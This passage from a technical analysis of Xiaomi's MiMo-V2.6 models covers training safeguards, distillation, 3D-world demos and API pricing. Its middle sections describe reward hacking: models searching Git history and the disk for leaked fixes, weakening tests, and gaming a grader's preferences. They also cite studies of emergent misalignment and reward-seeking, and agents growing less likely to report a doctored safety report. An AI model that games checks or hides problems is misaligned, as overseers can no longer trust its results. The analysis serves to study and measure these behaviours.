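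The leak may come from tasks in which the model has to rebuild a removed feature, though this is only a guess. Deleting later commits hides the answer to a repair task, because that is where the fix is. But the code for a removed feature is in earlier commits, so a rule that keeps all earlier history would keep the answer too.

### The hack agent

Xiaomi then had a "hack agent" attack the cleaned environments. The agent tried tricks from the early experiments, such as reading cached files or a preinstalled copy of the project, and looked for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi had never seen during training and that the cleaning didn't cover. Xiaomi blocked these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until the agent couldn't exploit any of the environments.

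The share of environments found to be exploitable therefore ended at zero. Xiaomi charts the earlier rounds but doesn't give their percentages in the text. It also doesn't report how good the agent was at finding leaks, which matters more than the starting share. Xiaomi could have measured this by planting leaks and counting how many the agent found.

Rare exploits are especially easy to miss. If an attempt has a 1% chance of finding a particular leak, ten attempts will all miss it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Training makes more than 750,000 attempts per model and reinforces the ones that succeed. The model also gets better at using its tools during training, so it may find leaks that the hack agent could not. If the 2,698 tasks that Zarov and colleagues examined went through this screening, the agent missed a fairly obvious leak in almost a fifth of them.

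### Audits and a reward of zero

During the run, Xiaomi regularly looked for new tricks in the records of attempts and used what it found to clean the environments further. It doesn't say what share of the attempts it checked.

The grader that ranks coding attempts also looked for copying. When it had evidence that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer, it changed the reward to zero, and the software recalculated the advantages. Suppose 5 of 16 attempts pass and one of those five copied the fix. Before any adjustment for quality, the advantages are:

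| Attempts | Tests alone | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest passes | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| The copied fix | +0.69 | −0.25 |
| Eleven failures | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The model now learns to avoid copying, and honest solutions get slightly more credit. But if the copied fix was the only pass, all 16 rewards become zero and the software discards the group, so training neither rewards nor discourages the copying. This will happen mostly on the hardest tasks.

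The rule also misses attempts in which the model looks for a leaked answer but doesn't find one. Suppose the model searches the disk for a newer copy of the program, finds nothing and then repairs the fault itself. Its solution doesn't depend on a leaked answer, so the attempt keeps its reward, and the failed search gets as much credit as the repair. The grader can rank such an attempt lower for poor conduct, but a passing attempt normally keeps a positive advantage. Training could therefore stop successful cheating without stopping the model from searching for leaked answers.

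### What "below 2%" means

Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout the run for both models. Each model made 752,640 attempts that counted towards training, so the limit is

0.02 × 752,640 ≈ 15,000 attempts

or about 500 per step. The real number of confirmed cases could be much smaller, because 2% is only an upper limit. If all of them were in coding, which made up 68% of the tasks, up to 2.9% of the coding attempts were confirmed hacks.

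These confirmed cases did little harm, provided the grader caught them in time to set their rewards to zero. The figure leaves out undetected hacks, which are the dangerous ones. If the checks caught half of all hacks, the true share could have been almost 4%, and if they caught a tenth, almost 20%. Xiaomi doesn't publish an estimate of how many hacks its checks missed.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers still lack a reliable way to measure reward hacking at scale. Most researchers read through the attempts afterwards, as Xiaomi did. The paper proposes building environments with hacks that a program can detect, so the count doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the record. A small set of such tasks in Xiaomi's run would have made the 2% much easier to interpret.

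It also isn't clear which kinds of cheating the figure covers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several besides copying, including weakening a test's checks and changing the settings that decide which tests run. Xiaomi's rule for setting rewards to zero refers only to leaked or outside answers. Office and design tasks have other weaknesses, since a model can score well on them by writing to suit the grading model's preferences. The report gives no separate figures for these tasks.

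I expect the low percentage is partly real, because Xiaomi removed many opportunities to cheat. But a model that can't reach the answer will have few confirmed hacks even if it tries to cheat every time.

### Do the models still try to cheat?

Gui tested this in sealed environments with 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Nine models, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, tried each task three times. The agents could read the code but not change it, they had no network access, and Gui had removed all later history. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. They typically began honestly and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history, then in Git's internal storage and finally across the whole disk.

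Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That would fit the gap in Xiaomi's rule, but the overall result doesn't show how often Flash searched, or whether it was an exception. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. For example, Gui puts listing the installed libraries in the most serious category, though a programmer might do that to understand an error. But Gui treats `git log --all` as ordinary work, while Xiaomi counted it as a sign of cheating in its earlier experiment. Two teams could therefore report very different rates for the same model.

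Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. NIST reports that the testing firm Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one website that had many of the answers lowered performance by about 15%. Xiaomi says it cut network access for its training tasks but doesn't say whether it did the same for its benchmark tests. DeepSWE should be less vulnerable to this kind of cheating than most benchmarks, because its tasks are original and have no published fixes to find.

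### Does the training change behavior elsewhere?

In several studies, researchers have trained models in environments that reward cheating and then tested them on other tasks. In 2025 Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training setup.

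In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov report that Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120b both learned to cheat and also cheated in environments quite unlike those in training, but did not show the severe misbehavior seen in the earlier work. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

How far reward hacking spreads to new kinds of exploit seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B on examples of exploits and testing them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Since models that are equally able to cheat can differ this much in how often they do, results from one model family are a poor guide to MiMo.

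All these experiments taught models to cheat, whereas Xiaomi trained its model not to, and restraint may not generalise as easily as cheating does. The model could learn that copying is wrong, or only that copying isn't rewarded in tasks like the ones Xiaomi trained it on. Either lesson would produce the same low rate of confirmed hacks.

Højmark and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate these possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model a reward-seeker if it does whatever it believes the grader rewards. To test for this, they fine-tune the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and users want another, then see which it follows. The contrast is needed because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain programming style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. When they tested versions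 of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training, the later versions sided with the grader more often.

Xiaomi reports no such test. Outsiders could do one on the published weights, but they would also need the version from just before this training run to learn whether the run made MiMo more of a reward-seeker.

The question will probably matter more for MiMo's successors. Rogero (2026) finds in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make cheating harder for both a hack agent and a grader to detect.

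### Safety tests of the finished models

The *MiMo-V2.6* report contains no safety or alignment tests of the finished models. Its benchmarks, including those on security, measure only what the models can do. The report doesn't measure how often Pro or Flash refuses a harmful request, deceives a user, ignores an explicit restriction, resists being stopped, or cheats when it can access the answer.

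Xiaomi may have run such tests without publishing them. It trained a safety specialist for V2.5-Pro, but the list of task types in V2.6's reinforcement learning has no safety category. Xiaomi also doesn't say in its report whether the models kept their earlier safety training. People who download the weights could train some of that training away, but they and Xiaomi's API customers would still benefit from knowing how the models behave as released.

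Avalon-M1 shows why it's worth testing behavior that training didn't target. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents and tested it at several points during the run. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to report the problem to a human as training went on. The researchers suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, though they didn't test that explanation. Xiaomi's run rewarded finished work in much the same way, and a similar change in MiMo would not appear in any of its published results.

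## Combining several teachers after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for many useful tasks nobody can reliably produce one. Xiaomi's examples are long game-development projects, scientific research and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots or other bodies). A program can check that a game starts, but not whether it is still fun after an hour.

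After the large run, Xiaomi therefore added a stage in which the model learns from several teacher models, some of which had learned these fields from worked examples. Xiaomi had already used the underlying method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), for V2-Flash. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 also adopted it.

### How on-policy distillation works

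The simplest way to pass on a teacher's skill is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's finished work. But the student then practices only in situations the teacher gets into. When it later makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it has no examples to go by and tends to make more mistakes.

In on-policy distillation, the student does the work itself:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. A teacher model processes the attempt and assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote, given everything before it.
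3. The training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.
4. The updated student makes new attempts.

In distillation, every token the student writes gets its own feedback instead of sharing one score with the whole rollout, so the student needs far fewer attempts than in reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, the student came close to the specialist's level in software repair after about 30,000 attempts, while the mixed reinforcement-learning run needed at least 150,000 to get near it. But distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill, and the specialist had needed about 150,000 attempts to learn it.

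The same experiment shows the benefit of using the student's own attempts. On-policy distillation, which does this, achieved 94% of the specialists' gains on average, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on the specialists' finished work and 33% for averaging their parameters.

### The formula and a two-token example

Xiaomi's report on V2-Flash measures the difference between student and teacher with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

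L(θ) = −E[ log ( π_domain(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) ) ]

- θ stands for the student's parameters.
- x is the prompt, yₜ is the token that the student wrote at position t, and y_<t is everything before it.
- π_θ is the student's probability for that token.
- π_domain is the probability from the teacher for the prompt's field.
- E averages over prompts and over the tokens that the student writes.

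Suppose an agent has just edited a program and can write only one of two tokens next, "test" or "submit":

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| submit | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |

The loss is −(0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92), or about 0.22. The number in the last column is the token's advantage, so training encourages "test" and discourages "submit". If the student's probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.03, and at 0.8 and 0.2 it reaches zero.

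The divergence is "reverse" because it averages over the student's tokens instead of the teacher's. It penalizes the student heavily for writing something the teacher would almost never write, but only lightly for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives.

With only two tokens, making one less likely makes the other more likely. A real vocabulary has many thousands, and Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that lowering one token's probability doesn't indicate what the student should write instead. Ma and colleagues also tried comparing the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at every position, but this did slightly worse, achieving 91% of the specialists' gains.

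For V2-Flash, Xiaomi by default combined the teacher's feedback with an advantage based on the task's score. V2.6 uses the teacher's feedback instead of the task's score at this stage, so the method can also be used on tasks that have no score.

### Starting in the middle of a task

Xiaomi calls the V2.6 version Multi-Prefix Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation, or MOPD2. A prefix is the stored history of a task up to one of the model's turns. According to the *MiMo-V2.6* report, the student starts from one of three places:

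| Variant | Where the student starts | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MOPD | At the beginning of the task | The whole attempt |
| Teacher-Prefix | Partway through a teacher's rollout | One turn |
| SFT-Prefix | Partway through a worked example | One turn |

Xiaomi uses the standard variant in fields that have a suitable teacher trained with reinforcement learning. For open-ended fields, it trains teachers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on synthetic worked examples. Xiaomi assigns a teacher to each task in advance, but it doesn't list the teachers or say how many it used.

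In a task of 40 steps, an agent might write 1,000 tokens at each step and get back a tool result of 2,000. To practice step 40, the student would ordinarily have to write 40,000 tokens and wait for 39 tool results. If it starts from a stored history, it writes only 1,000 tokens and doesn't have to wait for any tool results. It still has to process the 117,000 tokens of history, but reading is much faster than writing.

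Practicing each of the 40 steps once from stored histories takes 40,000 written tokens, the same as a whole attempt, which also gives the student feedback on every step. Stored histories do save the time spent on tools, and they let the student practice all 40 steps in parallel. Xiaomi can also reuse the same histories as the student improves.

### What borrowed histories can distort

Suppose the student tends to skip the tests after an edit. In the stored trajectory, the teacher ran them at step 12 and fixed a bug, so the student practices step 40 on a program without that bug. When the student works alone, it may reach step 40 with the bug still there, and it has never practiced recovering from that.

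Also, if nobody runs the new turn, a command that looks right to the teacher but would fail gets the same credit as one that would work.

Whole attempts have a different problem, because the student's mistakes can lead to situations that the teacher would never have got into and may judge badly. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this dilemma the "prefix trap". They prove that, at each step, the training objective differs from the ideal one by at most

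2B × (mismatch between the practiced histories and the student's own) + (teacher's average error on the practiced histories)

where B is an upper limit on the loss. Whole attempts make the first term zero, and the teacher's own histories keep the second one small.

In their tests on mathematics and search questions, stored histories worked about as well as whole attempts, or better. Training was at least four times as fast per rollout, and the student made no tool calls. But these tasks were short, with at most 16 tool calls in mathematics and four in search. The student also practiced each step only 0.6 times as often as the one before, so it practiced the tenth about 1% as often as the first. On a 40-step task with this schedule, it would almost never practice the last steps.

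Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, tested the idea on software repairs that took about 85 turns on average. The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, which solved 67.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Training | Tasks solved | Training time | Actions in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | – | – |
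| Whole attempts, feedback on one random turn | 57.7% | 7.5 hours | 310,000 |
| The same, without waiting for the slowest attempts | 57.1% | 5.5 hours | 308,000 |
| Stored teacher histories | 53.7% | 2.9 hours | 170,000 |
| Stored histories with three changes | 59.5% | 3.0 hours | 171,000 |

Plain stored histories saved a lot of time, but the student learned almost nothing from them. Feedback on only one turn worked well when the student had made all the earlier moves itself, so the one-turn limit wasn't the problem. Stored histories did better in two other tests, achieving about three-quarters of the gain from whole attempts on research questions and about two-thirds on software repair with a different pair of models.

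Hou and colleagues let the student take the first steps in about a tenth of the stored trajectories, skipped the updates where the teacher was least certain, and trained the student only on the 40% of turns that later events showed to be important. With these three changes, training on stored histories worked better than training on whole attempts.

Xiaomi's description of MOPD2 mentions none of the three. Keeping whole attempts in fields where Xiaomi has good teachers limits the risk, so the open-ended fields are the most exposed. Xiaomi is more concerned there about the teachers, whose worked examples may include few of the situations that arise after the student makes repeated mistakes. Starting from a worked example keeps the history close to the situations those examples cover.

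Other results support this concern. Hou and colleagues found that the teacher had low confidence in 35% of cases in the first three turns after taking over from the student, compared with 26% across all turns after the switch. Liao and colleagues found that a student learned best from histories produced by its own teacher, and less well from those of stronger models. So Xiaomi's choice is reasonable, but the student may still get too little practice at recovering from its own errors.

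### Did the stage improve V2.6?

Xiaomi doesn't separate the gains of this stage from those of reinforcement learning. DeepSWE is the only benchmark with published scores from both before and after this stage. Pro's score fell slightly, and Flash's rose by about two points. Scores fluctuated enough during the main run that neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

DeepSWE is also a poor test of this stage, because it measures coding, which reinforcement learning had already improved. At most, it can show that Pro and Flash kept their coding skills while learning from other teachers. None of the 17 benchmarks in Xiaomi's table is devoted to game development, scientific research or robots. No published measurement therefore supports the central claim that MOPD2 extends the models to fields without reliable checks.

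There is better evidence for V2-Flash, since Xiaomi published its scores from before and after distillation:

| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9, from reinforcement learning | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6, from reinforcement learning | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2, from reinforcement learning | 73.4 |
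| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7, from fine-tuning | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0, the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1, the student itself | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched the teachers trained with reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, the only benchmark whose best teacher came from fine-tuning, it gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. That is a bad sign for V2.6, which relies on fine-tuned teachers for its open-ended fields. Web research takes many steps, so the weak result may have been one reason for adding prefixes. Xiaomi could have shown whether the prefixes helped by reporting V2.6's BrowseComp score before and after MOPD2.

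Xiaomi also suggests repeating the cycle by training new specialists from the combined model. Ma and colleagues tried one more round in mathematics and instruction following, after which the combined model achieved 99% of the original specialists' gains, up from 94%. Repeating the cycle is close to what Xiaomi means by self-improvement, but the V2.6 report describes only one round.

### When teachers conflict

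MOPD sends each prompt to one teacher, so no token gets feedback from two teachers. Feedback from different teachers can still conflict, because it all changes the same parameters. V2-Flash's creative writing score fell by 3.9 points even though its teacher there was the student's own earlier version, which should have kept the score steady. Training in other fields most likely caused the drop. Training in one field can also improve results in another, which may explain the 4.1-point gain on difficult prompts.

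A teacher can also be too different from the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist, which they had trained from the same model as the student, with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B:

| Mathematics teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Specialist trained from the same model | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.6% | 51.6% |
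| Qwen3-235B-A22B, comparing 64 tokens | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The stronger teacher gave no clear benefit on one test and made the student worse on the other. With 64 tokens compared at each position, training collapsed after about 18 steps. At the start, the divergence between student and teacher was almost five times as large as with the specialist (0.19 against 0.04). The larger model assigned low probability to much of the student's writing, so its feedback mostly indicated what not to write.

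The origin of V2.6's fine-tuned teachers therefore matters. If Xiaomi trained them from the same model as the student, they probably started close to the student, but Xiaomi doesn't say in the report whether it did.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, Δ-MOPD, which calculates how a teacher's predictions changed during its specialist training and applies that change to the student's original predictions. This lets a teacher from a different model family pass on what it learned without passing on its style. A related method, TrustMOPD, uses such changes to set the weight given to each teacher's feedback.

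Other methods divide the work between teachers differently. *MOPD-Router* notes that most developers still choose the teacher by the prompt's field. That rule is crude for a task such as making a game, which needs programming, design and writing. H-OPD instead chooses between a text teacher and an image teacher at each token, according to their confidence. Open-MOPD and D³-MOPD keep one teacher per field but adjust how much training each field gets, and in their tests the student achieved more of the specialists' gains.

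## Building playable 3D worlds with several agents

At the release, Xiaomi also demonstrated the creation of a playable 3D world, a task that no benchmark in its technical report is devoted to. *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Xiaomi calls this "Vibe World". The name presumably comes from vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code.

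Franzen summarises the process, which has four steps:

1. A person supplies a text description, an image or a video.
2. Several agents build the scene and write its interaction logic, the code that decides what happens when the player moves or touches something.
3. The agents render the world, which means turning the code into pictures, and inspect the result.
4. They revise the code and look again.

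机器之心's *港科大（广州）联合腾讯AI平台部开源VibeWorlding，3D世界构建迎来Vibe Coding时刻？* (2026) describes VibeWorlding, a separate project with a very similar name. It is an open-source system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Tencent for building 3D worlds, and it came out about a month before MiMo-V2.6.

### The worlds Xiaomi showed

Mehta likens one of the games to Prince of Persia, a series about running and jumping through palaces. 新智元 describes an old Middle Eastern city with pyramids and minarets on the skyline, crowded sand-coloured houses, wooden scaffolding and roofs of different heights. The two articles may be describing the same world.

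新智元 praises the city's consistent style, steady frame rate and lack of clipping, a common fault in which objects pass through one another. Readers can judge the style from the article's animated clip, which is 550 pixels wide, but not how smoothly the world runs on a player's computer. The description mentions only camera movements, with no goal, enemies or rules, so this world may be more a place to look around than a game.

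The demonstrations included 3D modelling in Blender, a free design program. 新智元 shows a wireframe pickup truck whose wheel spokes, chassis rails and tailgate stay correctly aligned as it turns. Code suits this kind of object because a program can draw one spoke and repeat it every 60 degrees, so that all six match exactly. The article concludes that the model's spatial reasoning is as good as that of the leading closed models, but it shows no truck by any of them for comparison.

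Mehta adds that the model can compose music and use pictures from several cameras to control a Franka Panda robotic arm. Dotson lists "embodied simulation" among the demonstrations, so the arm was probably simulated.

None of these reports names the software that runs the worlds. For an earlier demonstration of V2-Pro, Xiaomi published a prompt for a tower-defence game, in which the player places towers to stop waves of enemies. The prompt asked for Three.js or Babylon.js, two code libraries that draw 3D scenes in a web browser, so the V2.6 worlds may run in a browser too.

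### How long it took and who did the work

Mehta's subheading promises a Prince of Persia clone "in a few minutes", but the article gives no measured time. The model's speed provides a rough check. Franzen quotes about 134 tokens a second for Pro, so one agent could write at most

134 × 300 ≈ 40,000 tokens

in five minutes. That could be enough for a few thousand lines of code, and so for a small game. It leaves little time for rendering the world, studying it and making repairs. Several agents working at once could do more in the same time, as could the faster UltraSpeed version. The figure might also cover only the first draft.

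How much people contributed is just as hard to judge. The Decoder reports that V2-Pro made the tower-defence game from a single short prompt that listed different kinds of towers and enemies, upgrades, levels of increasing difficulty, explosions, a score display and buttons to pause and restart. For the V2.6 worlds, neither Mehta nor 新智元 gives the prompt or says whether anyone asked for corrections along the way. The worlds would be much more impressive if they came from a single sentence than if they took twenty rounds of advice.

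### A world written as code

A 3D program stores shapes, their positions and their materials. Many times a second, it reads the player's controls, moves everything that should move, checks for collisions and draws the scene from the player's viewpoint. A falling character, for example, needs only two lines of arithmetic per frame:

new speed = old speed − 9.8 × time since the last frame

new height = old height + new speed × time since the last frame

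Once the code exists, an ordinary graphics chip can run the world without the AI model. If the player turns away from a tower and back, the tower is still there because its position is stored. A person can also change the world precisely, for instance by editing one number to make the character jump higher.

Many interactive world models instead generate each new view as an image, using the earlier views and the player's controls. Ten minutes of play at 30 frames a second takes 18,000 images, which the model has to keep consistent. The press release *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* (2026) describes consistency over space and time, and consistent physics, as persistent challenges. It reports that HiDream-O1-World scored 88.0 for consistency and 73.3 for physics on WBench, a test of such models.

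Writing code avoids much of this problem, but it makes detail harder to add. An image model can fill a street with dirt, worn stone and odd shadows because it was trained on many pictures of streets. In a coded world, an agent has to write each shape and surface or find a ready-made one. Reusing parts helps, and 新智元 credits MiMo with doing this in the city. A program with 20 house designs of 5,000 triangles each can place a thousand houses while storing only 100,000 triangles instead of five million.

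### Looking at the result

Pro takes images as input, so an agent can compare a screenshot of the world with the picture or description it started from. It might notice a door floating above the ground or sunlight coming through a roof. These faults may not produce an error message, so an agent that reads only text could easily miss them.

A model can build a game without seeing it. V2-Pro almost certainly wrote the tower-defence game this way, since even its successor, V2.5-Pro, handled only text. It could rely on its training on a great deal of similar code. This should work less well when the scene is unusual or the request is a photograph.

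A full-size screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 2,000 tokens of the model's million-token context window, so a hundred would fill a fifth of it. An agent can therefore look at screenshots repeatedly, even on a long job. The *MiMo-V2.6* report describes how the training system kept earlier screenshots in the model's stored record of the conversation, so an agent normally had to send only the new ones.

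In a modest example of self-correction, a different Xiaomi model ran into a Chinese font error while making a video and fixed it before continuing, according to Xiaomi. But it may have learned of the problem from an error message, which is easier than spotting a fault in a picture.

Some faults don't show in a screenshot at all. Suppose the code lets a character jump at 5 metres a second under normal gravity. The highest point of the jump is

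5² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 1.3 metres

If the only way forward is a ledge 1.5 metres up, the player can't finish the level, even if the ledge looks right. An agent would have to play the game or do this calculation to discover the problem. Franzen says the agents inspect rendered output, which could mean anything from viewing one still image to completing a full playthrough.

### Several agents on one world

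The ledge is also an example of what can go wrong when agents divide the work. One agent might build the palace while another programs the character, and each part could work by itself but the game would still be impossible. The agents need to agree beforehand on the jump height, the units of measurement and the names of shared objects, or one of them has to test the combined world and report the faults to the others.

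Coverage of the demonstration doesn't explain how the work was divided or how many agents took part. In October, Xiaomi again advertised Pro's ability to divide work among several agents, according to IT之家, but without details.

According to the technical report, a single training rollout could contain several agents, each with its own conversation and therefore its own context window. Together the agents can handle more material than one could, although no agent sees everything. All the text in a rollout normally shared one reward, so an agent that contributed a poor part to good work got the same credit as the others.

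Xiaomi made one exception, for attempts that the software stopped early because of a serious fault in one agent's conversation. The software could then leave the other agents' text out of the update, so that they weren't penalized for that fault. The report doesn't say how many training tasks used several agents, or whether any involved building worlds. Good teamwork in the demonstration could therefore come from training, careful instructions in the harness, or both.

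The main benefit of a team is probably speed. Suppose planning a world and joining its parts takes 10 minutes, and building the parts takes 50. One agent needs an hour. Four agents who share the building equally need

10 + 50/4 = 22.5 minutes

But the team will usually use more tokens, because all four agents have to read the plan and the shared code. Repairing parts that don't fit together can also use up the time saved.

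### What the measured results cover

Xiaomi trained the models on websites, games, 3D scenes and other visual tasks, but its own benchmark, MiMo Visual Coding, gives only an indirect idea of how well they build worlds. The report names two of its task types: making a website that a user has asked for, and writing code that reproduces an image. These were the final scores:

| Model | MiMo Visual Coding |
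|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 72.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 |

All five are within 4.3 points of one another, and Xiaomi doesn't publish the number of tasks, so the order could be partly chance. Pro's and Flash's scores rose during the reinforcement-learning run, but some improvement was to be expected, because the benchmark covers the same two broad kinds of work as the training.

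Design Arena provides an outside opinion. On this site, people compare designs that different models have made from the same prompt and vote for the ones they prefer. 新智元 reports these positions for MiMo-V2.6 at the release:

| Category | Among open-weight models | Among all models | Closed models ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, all kinds of design | 3rd | 8th | Opus 5 |
| Chat, websites only | 2nd | 4th | Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
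| Web applications built by agents | 2nd | 6th | Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

These are strong results, especially for websites. Pro led the open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, but in every category here, at least one other open-weight model ranked higher. Kimi K3 ranked below Pro in web applications.

新智元 doesn't give a ranking for games or 3D scenes. Skill with web applications should help with them, since a browser game is a web application with graphics and controls. But websites rarely need gravity, collisions or a route that the player can complete. Voters may also decide after a brief look, which favours games with an attractive first screen over games whose later levels work.

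### From a demonstration to a test

A few good worlds show that MiMo can make them, but not how often it succeeds. If one attempt in 20 produced a good world, 50 attempts would still have a 92% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Xiaomi may have needed far fewer attempts, but we can't tell from the finished worlds.

A proper test would use a fixed list of prompts that Xiaomi hadn't chosen and count every result. WBench has 289 cases, 1,058 turns of interaction and 22 measures, which shows that testing on this scale is practical. If a model succeeded in 60% of 289 cases, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, compared with about 15 if there were only ten cases.

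WBench's questions would need some changes for worlds made of code. Whether the program starts, whether the character gets stuck and whether the player can reach the end matter more than whether a tower is still there when the player turns round. A program could check much of this by playing each world many times, but people would still have to judge whether each world matched the request and was enjoyable.

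Testers would also need to record the time taken, the tokens used by all the agents and every correction a person makes. They could use these records to calculate the cost per working world. If an attempt costs $2 and one in four succeeds, a working world costs $8 on average, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts work.

To learn whether the team helps, testers could give the same prompts to a single agent with the same tools and the same total number of tokens. Without that limit, a team of four might do better only because it used four times as much computation. A second comparison could give both the same amount of time, since a person waiting for a game may care more about speed than token use. Testers could also run both versions with and without screenshots, to separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of seeing the world they are building.

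## Prices, speed and the choice between Pro and Flash

Companies that run MiMo-V2.6 for customers charge by the token, with one price for what the model reads (input) and another for what it writes (output). These are the prices per million tokens in Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on 18 November:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $0.435 (¥3) | $0.0036 (¥0.025) | $0.87 (¥6) |
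| Flash | $0.14 (¥1) | $0.0028 (¥0.02) | $0.28 (¥2) |
| Pro-UltraSpeed | $4.35 (¥30) | $0.036 (¥0.25) | $8.70 (¥60) |

Cached input, which is text the service processed in an earlier request, costs 99% less than new input on Pro and 98% less on Flash. Both models are half price for batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer. Web searches cost an extra $5 per 1,000 outside China, so an agent that searches 20 times adds 10 cents to the bill.

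Pro is cheap compared with models that score about as well, but by token price alone it isn't unusually cheap for a large open-weight model. Artificial Analysis gives the median prices for that class as $0.30 for input and $1.13 for output. Pro costs more than the median for input and less for output.

Xiaomi released Pro and Flash at V2.5's prices and hasn't changed them since. It had made the large cut earlier, in May. On 22 May, Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) listed V2.5-Pro at $1.00 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $3.00 for output, with all three doubled for prompts above 256,000 tokens. Five days later Xiaomi announced cuts of up to 99%, according to 财经网's *刷新旗舰模型全球推理速度！小米上线MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed模式* (2026), a reprint of company publicity. The 99% presumably refers to cached input in long prompts, which fell from $0.40 to $0.0036. New input in shorter prompts fell by 57%.

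### Why agents depend on the cache

A model keeps no memory between requests, so at every step the harness sends it the whole history again. Suppose each step of a job adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by tools. At step 100 the model reads 200,000 tokens, and all but the last 2,000 are repeats. The total input therefore grows with the square of the number of steps:

| Steps | Total input | Repeated input | Cost on Pro with caching | Cost without caching |
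|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 million | 2.5 million | $0.10 | $1.15 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 9.9 million | $0.21 | $4.48 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | 39.8 million | $0.49 | $17.66 |

A job with twice as many steps costs almost four times as much without caching, but a little over twice as much with Xiaomi's caching discount.

In practice, some repeated text misses the cache. A job with 10 million input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens costs

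9.5 × $0.0036 + 0.5 × $0.435 + 0.1 × $0.87 ≈ $0.34

on Pro, against $4.44 if Xiaomi charged the full price for all the input. Nearly two-thirds of the $0.34 pays for the half million tokens that weren't in the cache. If only 80% of the input were cached, the job would cost $0.99.

The harness therefore greatly affects the bill. The discount applies only to a prefix, an unbroken stretch from the start of the prompt that matches an earlier request. If the harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, or shortens an old tool result to save space, the service has to process everything after the change again.

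Xiaomi can afford a large discount because it stores the KV cache from earlier requests and only has to load it again. MiMo's mostly local attention keeps Pro's cache small, at about 10 gigabytes for a history of 200,000 tokens.

### What rivals charge

The next table shows what the same job, with 95% of its input cached, costs on several other models. The prices of three rivals come from the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai (*Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*, 2026; *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026; *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The price of GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model that OpenAI released at the end of September, comes from Inferse (2026). All four are October prices.

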